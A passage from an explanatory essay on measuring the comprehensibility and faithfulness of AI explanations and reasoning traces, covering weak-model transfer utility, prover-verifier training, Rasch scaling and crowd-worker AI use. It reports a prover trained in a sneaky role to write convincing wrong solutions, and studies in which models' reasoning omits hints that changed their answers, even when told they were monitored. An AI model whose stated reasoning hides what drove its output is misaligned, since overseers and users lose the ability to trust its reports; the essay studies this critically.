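The pattern is loose, though. Of the four most accurate models, two ranked first and third for transfer utility, while the other two ranked 9th and 11th. The published confidence interval for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, is much too narrow because Roytburg and colleagues resampled the traces but kept the same 12 models. It therefore doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which models they chose. The correlation was calculated from 36 points, one for each pairing of model and subject. Even if those points were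 independent, the interval would run from roughly −0.64 to −0.07.

The choice of problems may also have contributed. In one place the article limits the measure to problems that all the large models solved, but in another it includes every problem solved by the model that wrote the trace. If the second description is right, the more accurate models' traces included harder problems. Weak readers would do worse on those even if the traces were equally clear, and the measure has no baseline to correct for this.

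The weak readers gave similar rankings of which models' traces were useful, with an average correlation of 0.90. On a set of 151 mathematics problems, the ranking from Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, correlated at 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. The rankings showed no sign of an expertise reversal effect like the one with Othello's speech. This stability may not carry over to people, who, unlike models, can lose patience with steps they don't need.

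A trace can be graded as legible and still be of little use to a weaker model. Emmons and colleagues' grader rated GPT-OSS 120B's traces almost perfectly legible, but they helped the weak models little. Roytburg and colleagues also tried *reward models*, which developers use to score answers during training. Across individual traces, these scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, with correlations between about −0.09 and 0.02.

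### Whether weak models can find the mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces with high transfer utility are easier to check. A small model read a problem with a complete trace and judged whether the reasoning was fully correct. In some of the wrong traces, another model had planted an error and carried it through to the final answer. Others were natural failures on problems that most of the models got wrong.

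They measured *precision*, the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong. A checker with low precision raises many false alarms. The table gives Phi-3-Mini's precision on mathematics for six of the 11 models in this test.

| Model that wrote the traces | Transfer utility in mathematics | Precision, planted errors | Precision, natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
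| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.991 | 0.885 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.528 | 0.971 | 0.949 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.391 | 0.930 | 0.822 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.347 | 0.904 | 0.718 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.342 | 0.935 | 0.809 |

Across all 11 models, transfer utility correlated with precision at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural errors, which the models made themselves. Controlling for length lowered the correlations to 0.84 for planted errors and 0.48 for natural ones. The latter is not significant with so few models, so the evidence is stronger for planted errors.

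One might suspect that Phi-3-Mini did well as a checker on traces whose style happened to suit it, since it had also helped to measure transfer utility. But another small model, OLMo-3-7B, had no part in the main transfer scores, and its precision still correlated with them at about 0.7 for both kinds of error. (Llama-3.2-1B's results say little, because it was no better than chance at telling right traces from wrong ones.)

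On the science questions, the correlation for planted errors was 0.77 before controlling for length and −0.09 after. Phi-3-Mini did hardly better than chance on these questions, which left little for any measure of the traces to predict. Its balanced accuracy was 57 percent for planted errors and 54 percent for natural ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that it lacked the scientific facts it needed. A reader can redo a sum using only the trace, but she has to know the right value of a physical constant to notice a wrong one.

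### Training a model for a weak reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make solutions easier to check by training one model against another. A large model, the *prover*, solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, judged the solutions.

The training went in rounds. The verifier first learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and the prover then learned to write solutions that the verifier found convincing. These solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. In the next round, the verifier learned from these solutions too. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would have had little practice with wrong solutions that looked good, so the prover might have convinced it with a confident style.

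Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. This is the most direct evidence here on whether solutions that are clear to a model are also clear to people. When the researchers trained the prover only to get answers right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When they trained it against the verifier, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. This prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

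People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, so they tended to miss errors that the small model missed. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

The benefit for people depended on how the researchers trained the models. In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions, although these data also come from a flawed pilot. The verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train it, also mattered. A verifier one thousandth the size of the prover worked well, one as large as the prover led to strong performance but poor legibility, and one ten-thousandth the size made training unstable.

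Grade-school mathematics is an easy case for agreement between models and people because both can check each line with arithmetic they already know. The time limit probably matters too. A reader with 45 seconds can't work through a long solution, so training may have helped partly by keeping solutions short and orderly. With ten minutes, the same reader might have been able to follow the disorderly ones.

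### How far model readers agree with people

Roytburg and colleagues used human annotators only to help validate automatic labels, such as where a trace changed course, and didn't test how easily people could follow the traces. They say that legibility for weak models could differ from legibility for people.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used human readers to compare four kinds of reasoning for questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, short summaries of them, explanations that a model wrote afterwards, and correct reasoning that a program assembled from the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people for each kind rated five examples on five-point scales, then rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been.

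| Statement or question | Raw traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Assembled from facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was it? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are presumably means. Either way, the differences between the raw traces and the rest are large.

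The same researchers trained four small models on each kind of reasoning. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on the raw traces. The reasoning assembled from facts, which people found easiest to follow, was among the least useful for training. Reasoning that helps train a model can therefore be unpleasant for people to read. But learning from thousands of traces is different from reading one to solve or check a problem, so this is only indirect evidence about models as readers.

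The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood the reasoning, since nobody had to use it. Bhambri and colleagues chose questions that lay people could easily answer, and participants were shown the facts. Most could probably see why the answer was right without any reasoning, so a long trace would have given them little except more to read. On a problem they couldn't solve themselves, people might have wanted some of the steps that a summary leaves out.

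DeepSeek-R1's traces did well with both kinds of model reader. They scored about 99 percent for legibility with Emmons and colleagues' stricter and milder graders taken together, and came third of 12 for transfer utility, yet people rated them worst of four. These results are compatible, because the problems were different and people compared the traces with shorter texts rather than with other models' traces. They suggest that people and models are most likely to disagree about length. Every extra paragraph takes a person time and attention to read, but Emmons and colleagues tell their grader not to penalise a trace for being long or for exploring wrong paths, and transfer utility tends to rise with length (a correlation of 0.68).

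Users may never see the raw trace. Roytburg and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A legibility score for the trace of such a model describes symbols the user doesn't see, so a tester who wants to know how well users can understand the system has to test the summary. Kirchner and colleagues suggest deliberately separating the reasoning from the explanation, with one model that reasons without any legibility constraint and a second that turns the result into a justification people can check.

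A model reader's score is a proxy, and researchers can validate it as they would a count of rules. They could take traces from the same 12 models on the same problems, plant errors in some of them, and give people a fixed time to find the errors. If the models whose traces help weak readers most are also those whose errors people find most reliably, developers could use weak readers to choose between traces. Repeating the test with a longer time limit would show whether the ranking depends on how much people have time to read.

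## Combining the measurements into a degree of comprehensibility

A tester who has measured recognition, accuracy, time and effort still has to decide which of two explanations is easier to understand, and the measurements may disagree. The following comparison uses invented numbers to show how much the answer can depend on how the measurements are combined.

### An invented comparison

A developer has two formats for explaining the same rules and assigns 80 readers to them at random, 40 to each. Every reader studies one explanation and then answers 12 yes-or-no questions about new cases. Readers of format A get 80 percent right and take 40 seconds per question, while readers of format B get 65 percent right and take 25 seconds.

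Half of the 12 correct answers are "yes", so someone who always answers "no" scores only 50 percent. Even with balanced questions, though, guessing inflates both scores. Suppose a reader knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Her expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

```
k = (p − c) / (1 − c)
```

With c = 0.5, format A's corrected score is 0.60 and format B's is 0.30. The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, since format B's 65 percent would give 0.53 on questions with four options. Here it doubles both the difference between the formats and the uncertainty, so the evidence is no stronger. It also assumes that readers either know an answer or guess blindly, which isn't true of a reader who has taken the grandparent rules to mean "grandfather".

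### Speed and accuracy in one number

Multiplying accuracy by questions answered per minute gives correct answers per minute. Readers average 1.20 with format A and 1.56 with format B, so format B now looks better. Vandierendonck (2021) calls this measure the *rate correct score* in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*.

The measure also rewards people who don't read at all. Someone who clicks at random every five seconds gets six correct answers per minute, far more than anyone who tries to understand the explanation. Using the corrected scores removes this advantage and reverses the order again:

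| Measure | Format A | Format B | Better format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80% | 65% | A |
| Corrected for guessing | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Time per question | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | B |
| Correct answers per minute | 1.20 | 1.56 | B |
| Corrected answers per minute | 0.90 | 0.72 | A |

Psychologists often use the *inverse efficiency score*, which divides the mean time for correct answers by the proportion correct. If correct and wrong answers take equally long, the score is 50 seconds for format A and 38 for format B, so it also favours B. *Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traced how the score became popular. Many researchers cite a 1978 chapter that doesn't contain the formula, or a 1983 book that uses it only as an illustration. Simulations show that the score mostly follows response time and differs between groups that have the same ability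 but different levels of caution. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* also found that the score mainly captured time in data from real participants.

Liesefeld and colleagues recommend the *balanced integration score* instead. It expresses accuracy and time in standard deviations and subtracts time from accuracy, so both count equally. Vandierendonck objects that the average score is zero in every sample, so scores from different experiments can't be compared.

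Standardising also makes the result depend on how much the readers' speeds vary. In the invented comparison, suppose that accuracy has a standard deviation of 24 points across the 80 readers, which puts format A 0.63 standard deviations ahead on accuracy. If the times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, format A is 1.0 behind on time and format B wins overall. If they have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, format A is only 0.5 behind and wins, even though the average speed and accuracy for each format are unchanged. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for studying mental ability, but it is a strange way to decide how much a mistake matters.

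### How certain the difference is

If the 480 answers for each format were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point difference in accuracy would run from about 9 to 21 points. But a reader who misunderstands the rules will probably get several questions wrong, so her 12 answers contain less information than one answer from each of 12 people.

If two answers by the same reader have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is larger by a factor of

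```
1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2
```

The 480 answers then provide only as much information as 150 independent ones, so the interval widens to about 5 to 25 points. Format A is still more accurate, but its advantage could be small or very large.

Recruiting more readers reduces the margin of error more than asking each reader more questions. Asking each reader 24 questions lowers it only from 10 points to 9.3, while recruiting 80 readers per format lowers it to 7. If the true difference is 10 points, say 75 percent against 65, a test with 40 readers per format would reach significance slightly less than half the time. Raising that rate to 80 percent would take about 87 readers per format.

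### Order or distance

We can conclude from the corrected scores that format A is twice as comprehensible as format B only if the scores form a *ratio scale*, with a meaningful zero and equal units. Seconds form such a scale, since 40 seconds is twice as long as 20, but an explanation that takes readers twice as long isn't necessarily half as comprehensible.

An *ordinal scale* only ranks items. Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility, which compares two models by their users' mistakes, is ordinal. An *interval scale* also has meaningful distances, so a step of a given size means the same anywhere on the scale.

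Raising readers' scores from 50 to 65 percent may take a much smaller improvement in an explanation than raising them from 85 to 100, so percentages may not form an interval scale. *A Multi-Marker Genetic Association Test Based on the Rasch Model* points out that adding up scores assumes that each extra point means an equal change, whichever item it comes from. A tester who knows only that readers scored higher with one format than with another can rank the two formats, but needs further assumptions to say how much more comprehensible one is.

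### Readers and explanations on one scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model that makes such assumptions explicit. According to *A preference-based item response theory model to measure health*, he originally intended it for reading skills. It gives each reader an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ on the same scale. The probability P of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

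```
P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))
ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ
```

The unit for both ability and difficulty is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A reader whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, which rises to 73 percent if her ability is one logit higher.

Stenner and Stone (2004), in *Does the Reader Comprehend the Text*, apply the same idea to ordinary texts. They ask whether someone understands a text because she is a good reader or because the text is easy, and model comprehension as the difference between her ability and the text's readability. (Stenner worked for MetaMetrics, the company behind the Lexile scale for readers and books.) This would let Doran and colleagues speak of "a system's comprehensibility" even though readers differ, because the symbols would have one difficulty and each reader's success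 would also depend on her ability.

To apply the model to explanations, one can treat the format as something that makes every question easier or harder by a fixed amount. If the average reader has an ability of zero, a score of 80 percent puts format A at −1.39 logits, and 65 percent puts format B at −0.62. Format A is thus easier by 0.77 logits. (This treats each group as a single average reader. A proper analysis would estimate every reader and question separately.)

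Suppose a later test compares format B with a new format C, using more capable readers who score 80 percent with B and 88 percent with C. Format C is then 0.61 logits easier than B. Format A was 0.77 logits easier than B, so under the model, A is slightly easier than C, even though C had the higher score. With 40 readers per group, the gap of 0.16 logits is too small to trust, but the example shows how a shared format can link two experiments. It also shows why eight points near the top of the scale can reflect almost as large a difference in ease as 15 points lower down.

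People who take both tests can also provide the link. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* (Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz, 2026) compared paper and computer versions of a Turkish exam in English, which had no questions in common. In each of four pairs of versions, between 1,892 and 2,464 people had taken both, and the estimated difference between paper and computer was at most about 0.17 logits. This small difference can't be attributed to the medium alone, because the two versions also had different questions and took place 15 to 48 days apart. An experiment on explanations would face the same problem if each format came with its own questions.

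### What the model assumes

The model has to fit the answers before the distances mean anything, as *Transformation of Rasch model logits for enhanced interpretability* stresses. It assumes that:

- one underlying ability explains the answers, and more of it never makes a correct answer less likely;
- a reader's answers are independent of one another once her ability is taken into account;
- every question separates strong readers from weak ones equally well;
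- the questions measure the same thing in every group of readers.

Tests of comprehensibility can easily violate these assumptions. The reader who settles on "grandfather" will get every question about grandmothers wrong for the same reason, so her answers aren't independent. If some questions require tracing a recursive rule and others only require knowing a word, they probably draw on more than one ability.

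Yes-or-no questions cause a further problem because the model doesn't account for guessing. It predicts that a reader two logits below average will get 35 percent right with format A and 20 percent with format B, but random guessing would get about 50 percent right. Testers can reduce the problem by asking open questions. They can also add a guessing term, but the result is no longer a simple Rasch model.

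These restrictions let researchers test whether the assumptions hold. *Using Item Response Theory Models in Scaling Severity Scores in Alcohol Research* notes that the Rasch model corresponds to adding up the answers, but that the model makes the assumptions behind that sum explicit.

### When novices and experts disagree

The model fails more seriously when some readers find one format easier and others find the other easier. Under the model, experts can do better than novices with both formats, but format A must be 0.77 logits easier than the other format for every reader.

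Suppose half the readers of each format were novices and half were experts, with these invented scores:

| Readers | Format A | Format B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 85% | 50% |
| Experts | 75% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 65% |

The averages are the same as before, but novices were only guessing with format B, while experts did slightly better with B than with A. A difference of 0.77 logits describes neither group. With 20 readers in each cell, the experts' five-point difference is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 13 points. But the contrast between the two groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

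The Othello experiment found a much clearer reversal, and *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites several studies that found similar results with other texts. Testers should therefore estimate the difference between formats separately for each important group before putting the formats on a common scale. If the order of the formats differs between groups, each group needs a separate scale.

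### One number or a profile

A single number makes it easy to choose between systems and lets a buyer set a minimum standard. It also makes selective reporting harder, because when a tester publishes four measurements, the seller can quote the most flattering one and leave out the rest.

Reporting recognition, accuracy, time and effort separately gives more guidance on what to improve than a single total, which can hide where readers struggle. Suppose 90 percent of readers in both groups recognise what the symbols stand for. Format B's lower accuracy then probably comes from trouble reasoning with the symbols, so replacing its words won't help much. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study that keeps such measurements separate. Participants first answered questions about an AI system's predictions, such as which single change would give an applicant a score of 50, and then rated how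 easy the explanation was to understand.

A profile is enough to rank two formats when one is better on every measurement, because no choice of weights can then reverse the order. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much time it is worth spending to avoid a mistake. Format A takes 15 seconds longer per question and prevents 0.15 mistakes per question, which is 100 extra seconds per mistake avoided. If the accuracy difference is anywhere from 5 to 25 percentage points, that figure is between 60 and 300 seconds, and uncertainty in the time difference would widen the range. A doctor choosing a treatment would gladly spend that long to avoid a mistake, but someone sorting holiday photographs wouldn't.

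A profile therefore seems better for reporting comprehensibility, while a single number seems better for making decisions, provided that its weights are based on the intended use. Correct answers per minute also has weights, but the formula sets them, so nobody has to justify them.

### The same readers or different ones

Giving each reader both formats would make the comparison more precise, because a reader's ability would affect both scores. If it affected them equally, 40 people, half as many as before, answering 12 questions with each format would narrow the interval to about 10 to 20 points.

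But readers who have understood the rules from format A will still understand them when they see format B. Suppose everyone scores 80 percent with A, while readers score 75 percent with B if they start with A and 65 percent if they start with B. Format B then averages 70 percent, and the difference between the formats shrinks from 15 points to 10. Varying the order reveals this effect but doesn't remove it from the average. Testers can give each reader a different set of rules for each format, vary which set goes with which format between readers, and check the result against the scores from each reader's first format alone.

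The choice also affects how cautious readers are. People who see only an easy format may speed up and make careless mistakes, while those who see only a hard one may slow down. In Vandierendonck's simulations, mixing the conditions at random within each person spread these habits evenly across conditions, so the combined measures reliably detected the real difference. Such mixing is practical for short explanations that stay on the screen, but hardly for rules that readers must study and then apply from memory. For experiments with different people in each group, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, defend the balanced integration score as a control for differences in caution. Vandierendonck is less comfortable with this use, because one person's speed can then offset another's accuracy.

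### Which readers to leave out

Excluding careless readers can change the result if the format affects who looks careless. Suppose ten of format B's readers were lost and guessed every answer, scoring 50 percent. If the tester drops them for inattention, the other 30 average 70 percent and a third of format A's advantage disappears, even though the ten may have guessed because the explanation was bad.

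It is safer to screen people before assigning them to a format, but *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* reports that screening with attention checks can make people deliberate more, which could affect how they perform on mental tasks. If testers exclude people after assignment, they should publish the result both with and without those people. Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz did this for the 4 to 6 percent of people whose two exam results were inconsistent, and the estimates hardly changed.

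### Readers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can now give the explanation and the questions to an AI model, in which case the tester measures how comprehensible the symbols are to the model. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their records on Prolific. AI had helped with 1 percent of 712,930 submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only people who agreed to share their histories, and most of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

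Studies based on typing and pasting give higher figures. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found signs that about 9 percent of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 had used AI or otherwise outsourced their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected the same of 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk, based on a survey that summer of about 50 people per platform. Both studies included open-ended questions, which may invite more AI use than the average Prolific task. Pasting is also only indirect evidence of AI use, since some people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in.

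AI agents can also complete whole surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such agents with five tests. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. The tests may miss people who use AI for only some answers.

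If readers who use AI do equally well with either format, the observed difference shrinks in proportion to their share of the sample. A true difference of 15 points would appear as 14.9 if 1 percent of readers used AI, 13.7 if 9 percent did, and 2.4 if 84 percent did. The bias is harder to predict if readers use AI more often when the explanation is hard, because that would raise format B's score in particular.

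It is also unclear whether AI help raises scores. Asher and colleagues found that the flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67 percent of suspected users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect the platform. Suspected users weren't faster, so testers can't rely on short response times to find them.

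A test with yes-or-no questions is particularly exposed to workers answering with AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended questions. Workers were paid for all 60 submissions that visibly broke a ban on AI and had a known payment decision, so they had little to lose. Testing even a small group in person would show whether the online result holds up. The 2018 and 2019 Mechanical Turk experiments on rules predate ChatGPT, so they don't have this problem, but repeating them the same way today would be risky.

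### Fixing the measure in advance

In the invented comparison, format A scores higher on accuracy and format B on correct answers per minute, so someone who prefers one format can report only the measure that favors it. Both calculations are right, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the other favors the other format. Testers should therefore register the main measure, any correction for guessing, the number of readers and the rules for excluding people before collecting data.

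Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change the measures they registered. In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, the researchers registered accuracy and the rate correct score, but switched to the balanced integration score after concluding that accuracy didn't reflect performance well and that the rate correct score had too many limitations. They disclosed the change and published the analysis code for each measure, so others can check whether the switch affected the result.

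## Checking whether an easy explanation is also true of the system

An explanation can be quick to read and easy to apply even if it is false. A system that is comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense may still be opaque, and the definition doesn't require its symbols to have played any part in producing the output. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and adds the words "income too low". Applicants understand this at once, but if the system actually based its decision on the postcode, and a separate program added a plausible reason afterwards, the explanation misleads them.

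*Faithfulness* is the extent to which an explanation reports what produced the output. A comprehension test may not reveal that an explanation is unfaithful. If the tester marks answers against the explanation, a reader who correctly applies "income too low" to ten new applicants gets full marks, even if the system treats those applicants differently.

### Changing what the explanation names

One way to test the bank's explanation is to raise the income on the application, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again. If the system now accepts the application, the income mattered. If it still rejects the application, the explanation is suspect but not refuted, because the applicant may have had two faults that were each enough for a rejection. Changing the postcode instead can reveal a cause that the explanation left out. The changed case should also be realistic, because the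 system may treat a trainee who earns a million a year very differently from ordinary applicants.

To test a language model's explanations, researchers often add a hint to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models mentioned such hints in 20.7 percent of cases. When asked afterwards whether they had seen the hint, they answered yes in 1,896 of 1,908 cases (99.4 percent). Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored did not significantly change how often they mentioned the hint (21.8 percent of cases).

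The study attributes the gap to "deliberate omission", but its results don't establish that. A model asked about a hint can find it in the prompt, so its "yes" doesn't prove that it used the hint, let alone that it chose to hide it. The most informative cases are those in which the hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, since there is little reason to expect a trace to mention a hint that the model ignored.

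### Which steps of a trace matter

A complete trace can also mislead readers if they can't tell which of its steps influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered and checked whether other models could tell this from the text.

They cut a trace off after each step, let the model continue from there 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original trace. The importance of a step is the change in that proportion:

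```
importance = P(same answer, given the trace including the step)
           − P(same answer, given the trace before the step)
```

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake in the setup, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The two remarks look much alike, but the first changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign. The second remark raised the proportion from about 52 to 94 percent, so its importance was 0.42.

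Du and colleagues called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95 percent sure that it changed the proportion by more than 10 percentage points. With fifty continuations, comparing two neighbouring positions would reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, so they looked for stretches of the trace where the proportion stayed level and compared whole stretches. When they selected steps using half of the continuations, 97 to 99 percent of those steps held up in the other half. The method works less well when the proportion rises gradually. In simulations of a rise spread over ten steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 67 percent of the time.

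The traces came from three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, which each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. The problems ranged from school exercises to competition questions. Most of the traces were fairly short because the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning mode. They also tested the smallest model with that mode on, using three of the six problem sets and leaving out its longest traces.

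Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 percent of the steps in the smallest model's short traces and about 0.5 percent in its long ones. In short traces that ended in a correct answer, steps in which the model expressed doubt or checked its work were the most likely to be consequential.

Four language models then acted as judges. Each saw a problem, its correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated how important that step was. Du and colleagues scored how well these estimates separated consequential steps from the rest. Ranking the steps at random scores about 0.02. Because the measurements of importance are uncertain, even a judge who knew each step's true importance would score only about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on five of the problem sets and 0.080 on the sixth.

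Training the judges on measured importance helped, but mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table covers the 0.5 percent of steps that the trained judges ranked highest. The ceiling is an estimate of the best result possible given the measurement noise.

| Final answer | Problems | Share that were consequential | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | From the sets used in training | 55–60% | 61–62% |
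| Wrong | From a new set | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct | From the sets used in training | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | From a new set | 18–29% | 56% |

Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be easier for judges partly because the model often invents them in the last step, and a judge can learn to pick that step. In correct traces, the judges mostly failed to find the steps that made the difference.

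The judges' task would be hard even if the model wrote clearly, because a reader can't tell how much a step mattered without knowing what the model would probably have written otherwise. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of the expression is necessary, but that step's measured importance is zero because the model would have reached the correct answer anyway. A step with no measured importance can therefore be a true and necessary part of the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't reliably identify the turning points of a trace from its text, but it doesn't show that the text is false. It also used no human judges, and larger models might write traces whose turning points are easier to spot.

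For the same reason, another of the study's conclusions may not follow. With the long reasoning mode on, the share of traces in which the model was likely to answer correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 percent. Du and colleagues infer that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the 50 continuations also contain reasoning, so the model may still have needed to reason and just been likely to do it well.

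They also applied their measure to the hint test, using 100 stories in which most online readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. When they added to the prompt that an expert disagreed with that verdict, the smallest model gave the expert's verdict on 95 stories, compared with 37 without the addition. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. The model still wrote about the author's motives and the other person's feelings, but in most cases no single step noticeably changed its eventual verdict. A reader who judged the trace by its arguments would overestimate how much they influenced that verdict.

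### A faithful formula and a missed mistake

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people notice when the system is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the study at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in 2021.) Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and people either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. The clear model with two features was:

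```
price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000
```

Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and almost always the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001; about 0.9 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistic). By the standards of a comprehension test, the formula was clearly the best explanation. But on ordinary apartments, these people followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions (p = 0.5), although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

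The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms there are. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The table shows the results for this apartment in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the formula |
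| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | | less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | no clear difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | no clear difference (p = 0.996) |

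The harmful effects are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and specific to very odd apartments. For a less odd one, with two bathrooms and one bedroom, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people with information, and so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning in the fourth experiment fits this explanation, but the warning would also have helped people who had noticed the rooms and trusted the formula anyway. The evidence that the warning removed the harm is weaker for a second odd apartment in that experiment, where some of the difference between the groups may have remained (p = 0.101). The third experiment is more useful to designers, because the formula didn't harm people who had already estimated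 the price themselves.

The formula also helped the researchers, who knew what to look for. They saw from it how much weight the model put on bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. Participants had the same formula, but nobody had asked them to search it for weaknesses.

The repetitions come from the same team. Other researchers have tested the general idea on different tasks, with mixed results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared a transparent model with a hidden one in a study of 280 people and found no significant effect on their errors (p = 0.09), though the trend favoured the transparent model. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations based on features or examples helped people rely on an AI system's advice more appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023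 review, found studies in which explanations helped, studies in which they didn't, and a few in which people with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone.

An explanation may help only when it lets people check the particular mistake the system made. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an AI system helped people look for faults in images, with or without highlighting where it detected one. The highlights helped when the system reported a fault that didn't exist, presumably because people could look at the spot and see nothing wrong. They didn't help significantly when the system missed a fault or highlighted the wrong place. The apartment formula was similarly unhelpful because the mistake lay in something it left out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports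 cases in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice, so the apartment result doesn't always hold.

### Several explanations from the same symbols

People in the apartment experiments received a complete formula, but a comprehensible system may emit only a few words, and the reader has to supply the connections. Doran and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, because users with different background knowledge may deduce different explanations of the same decision.

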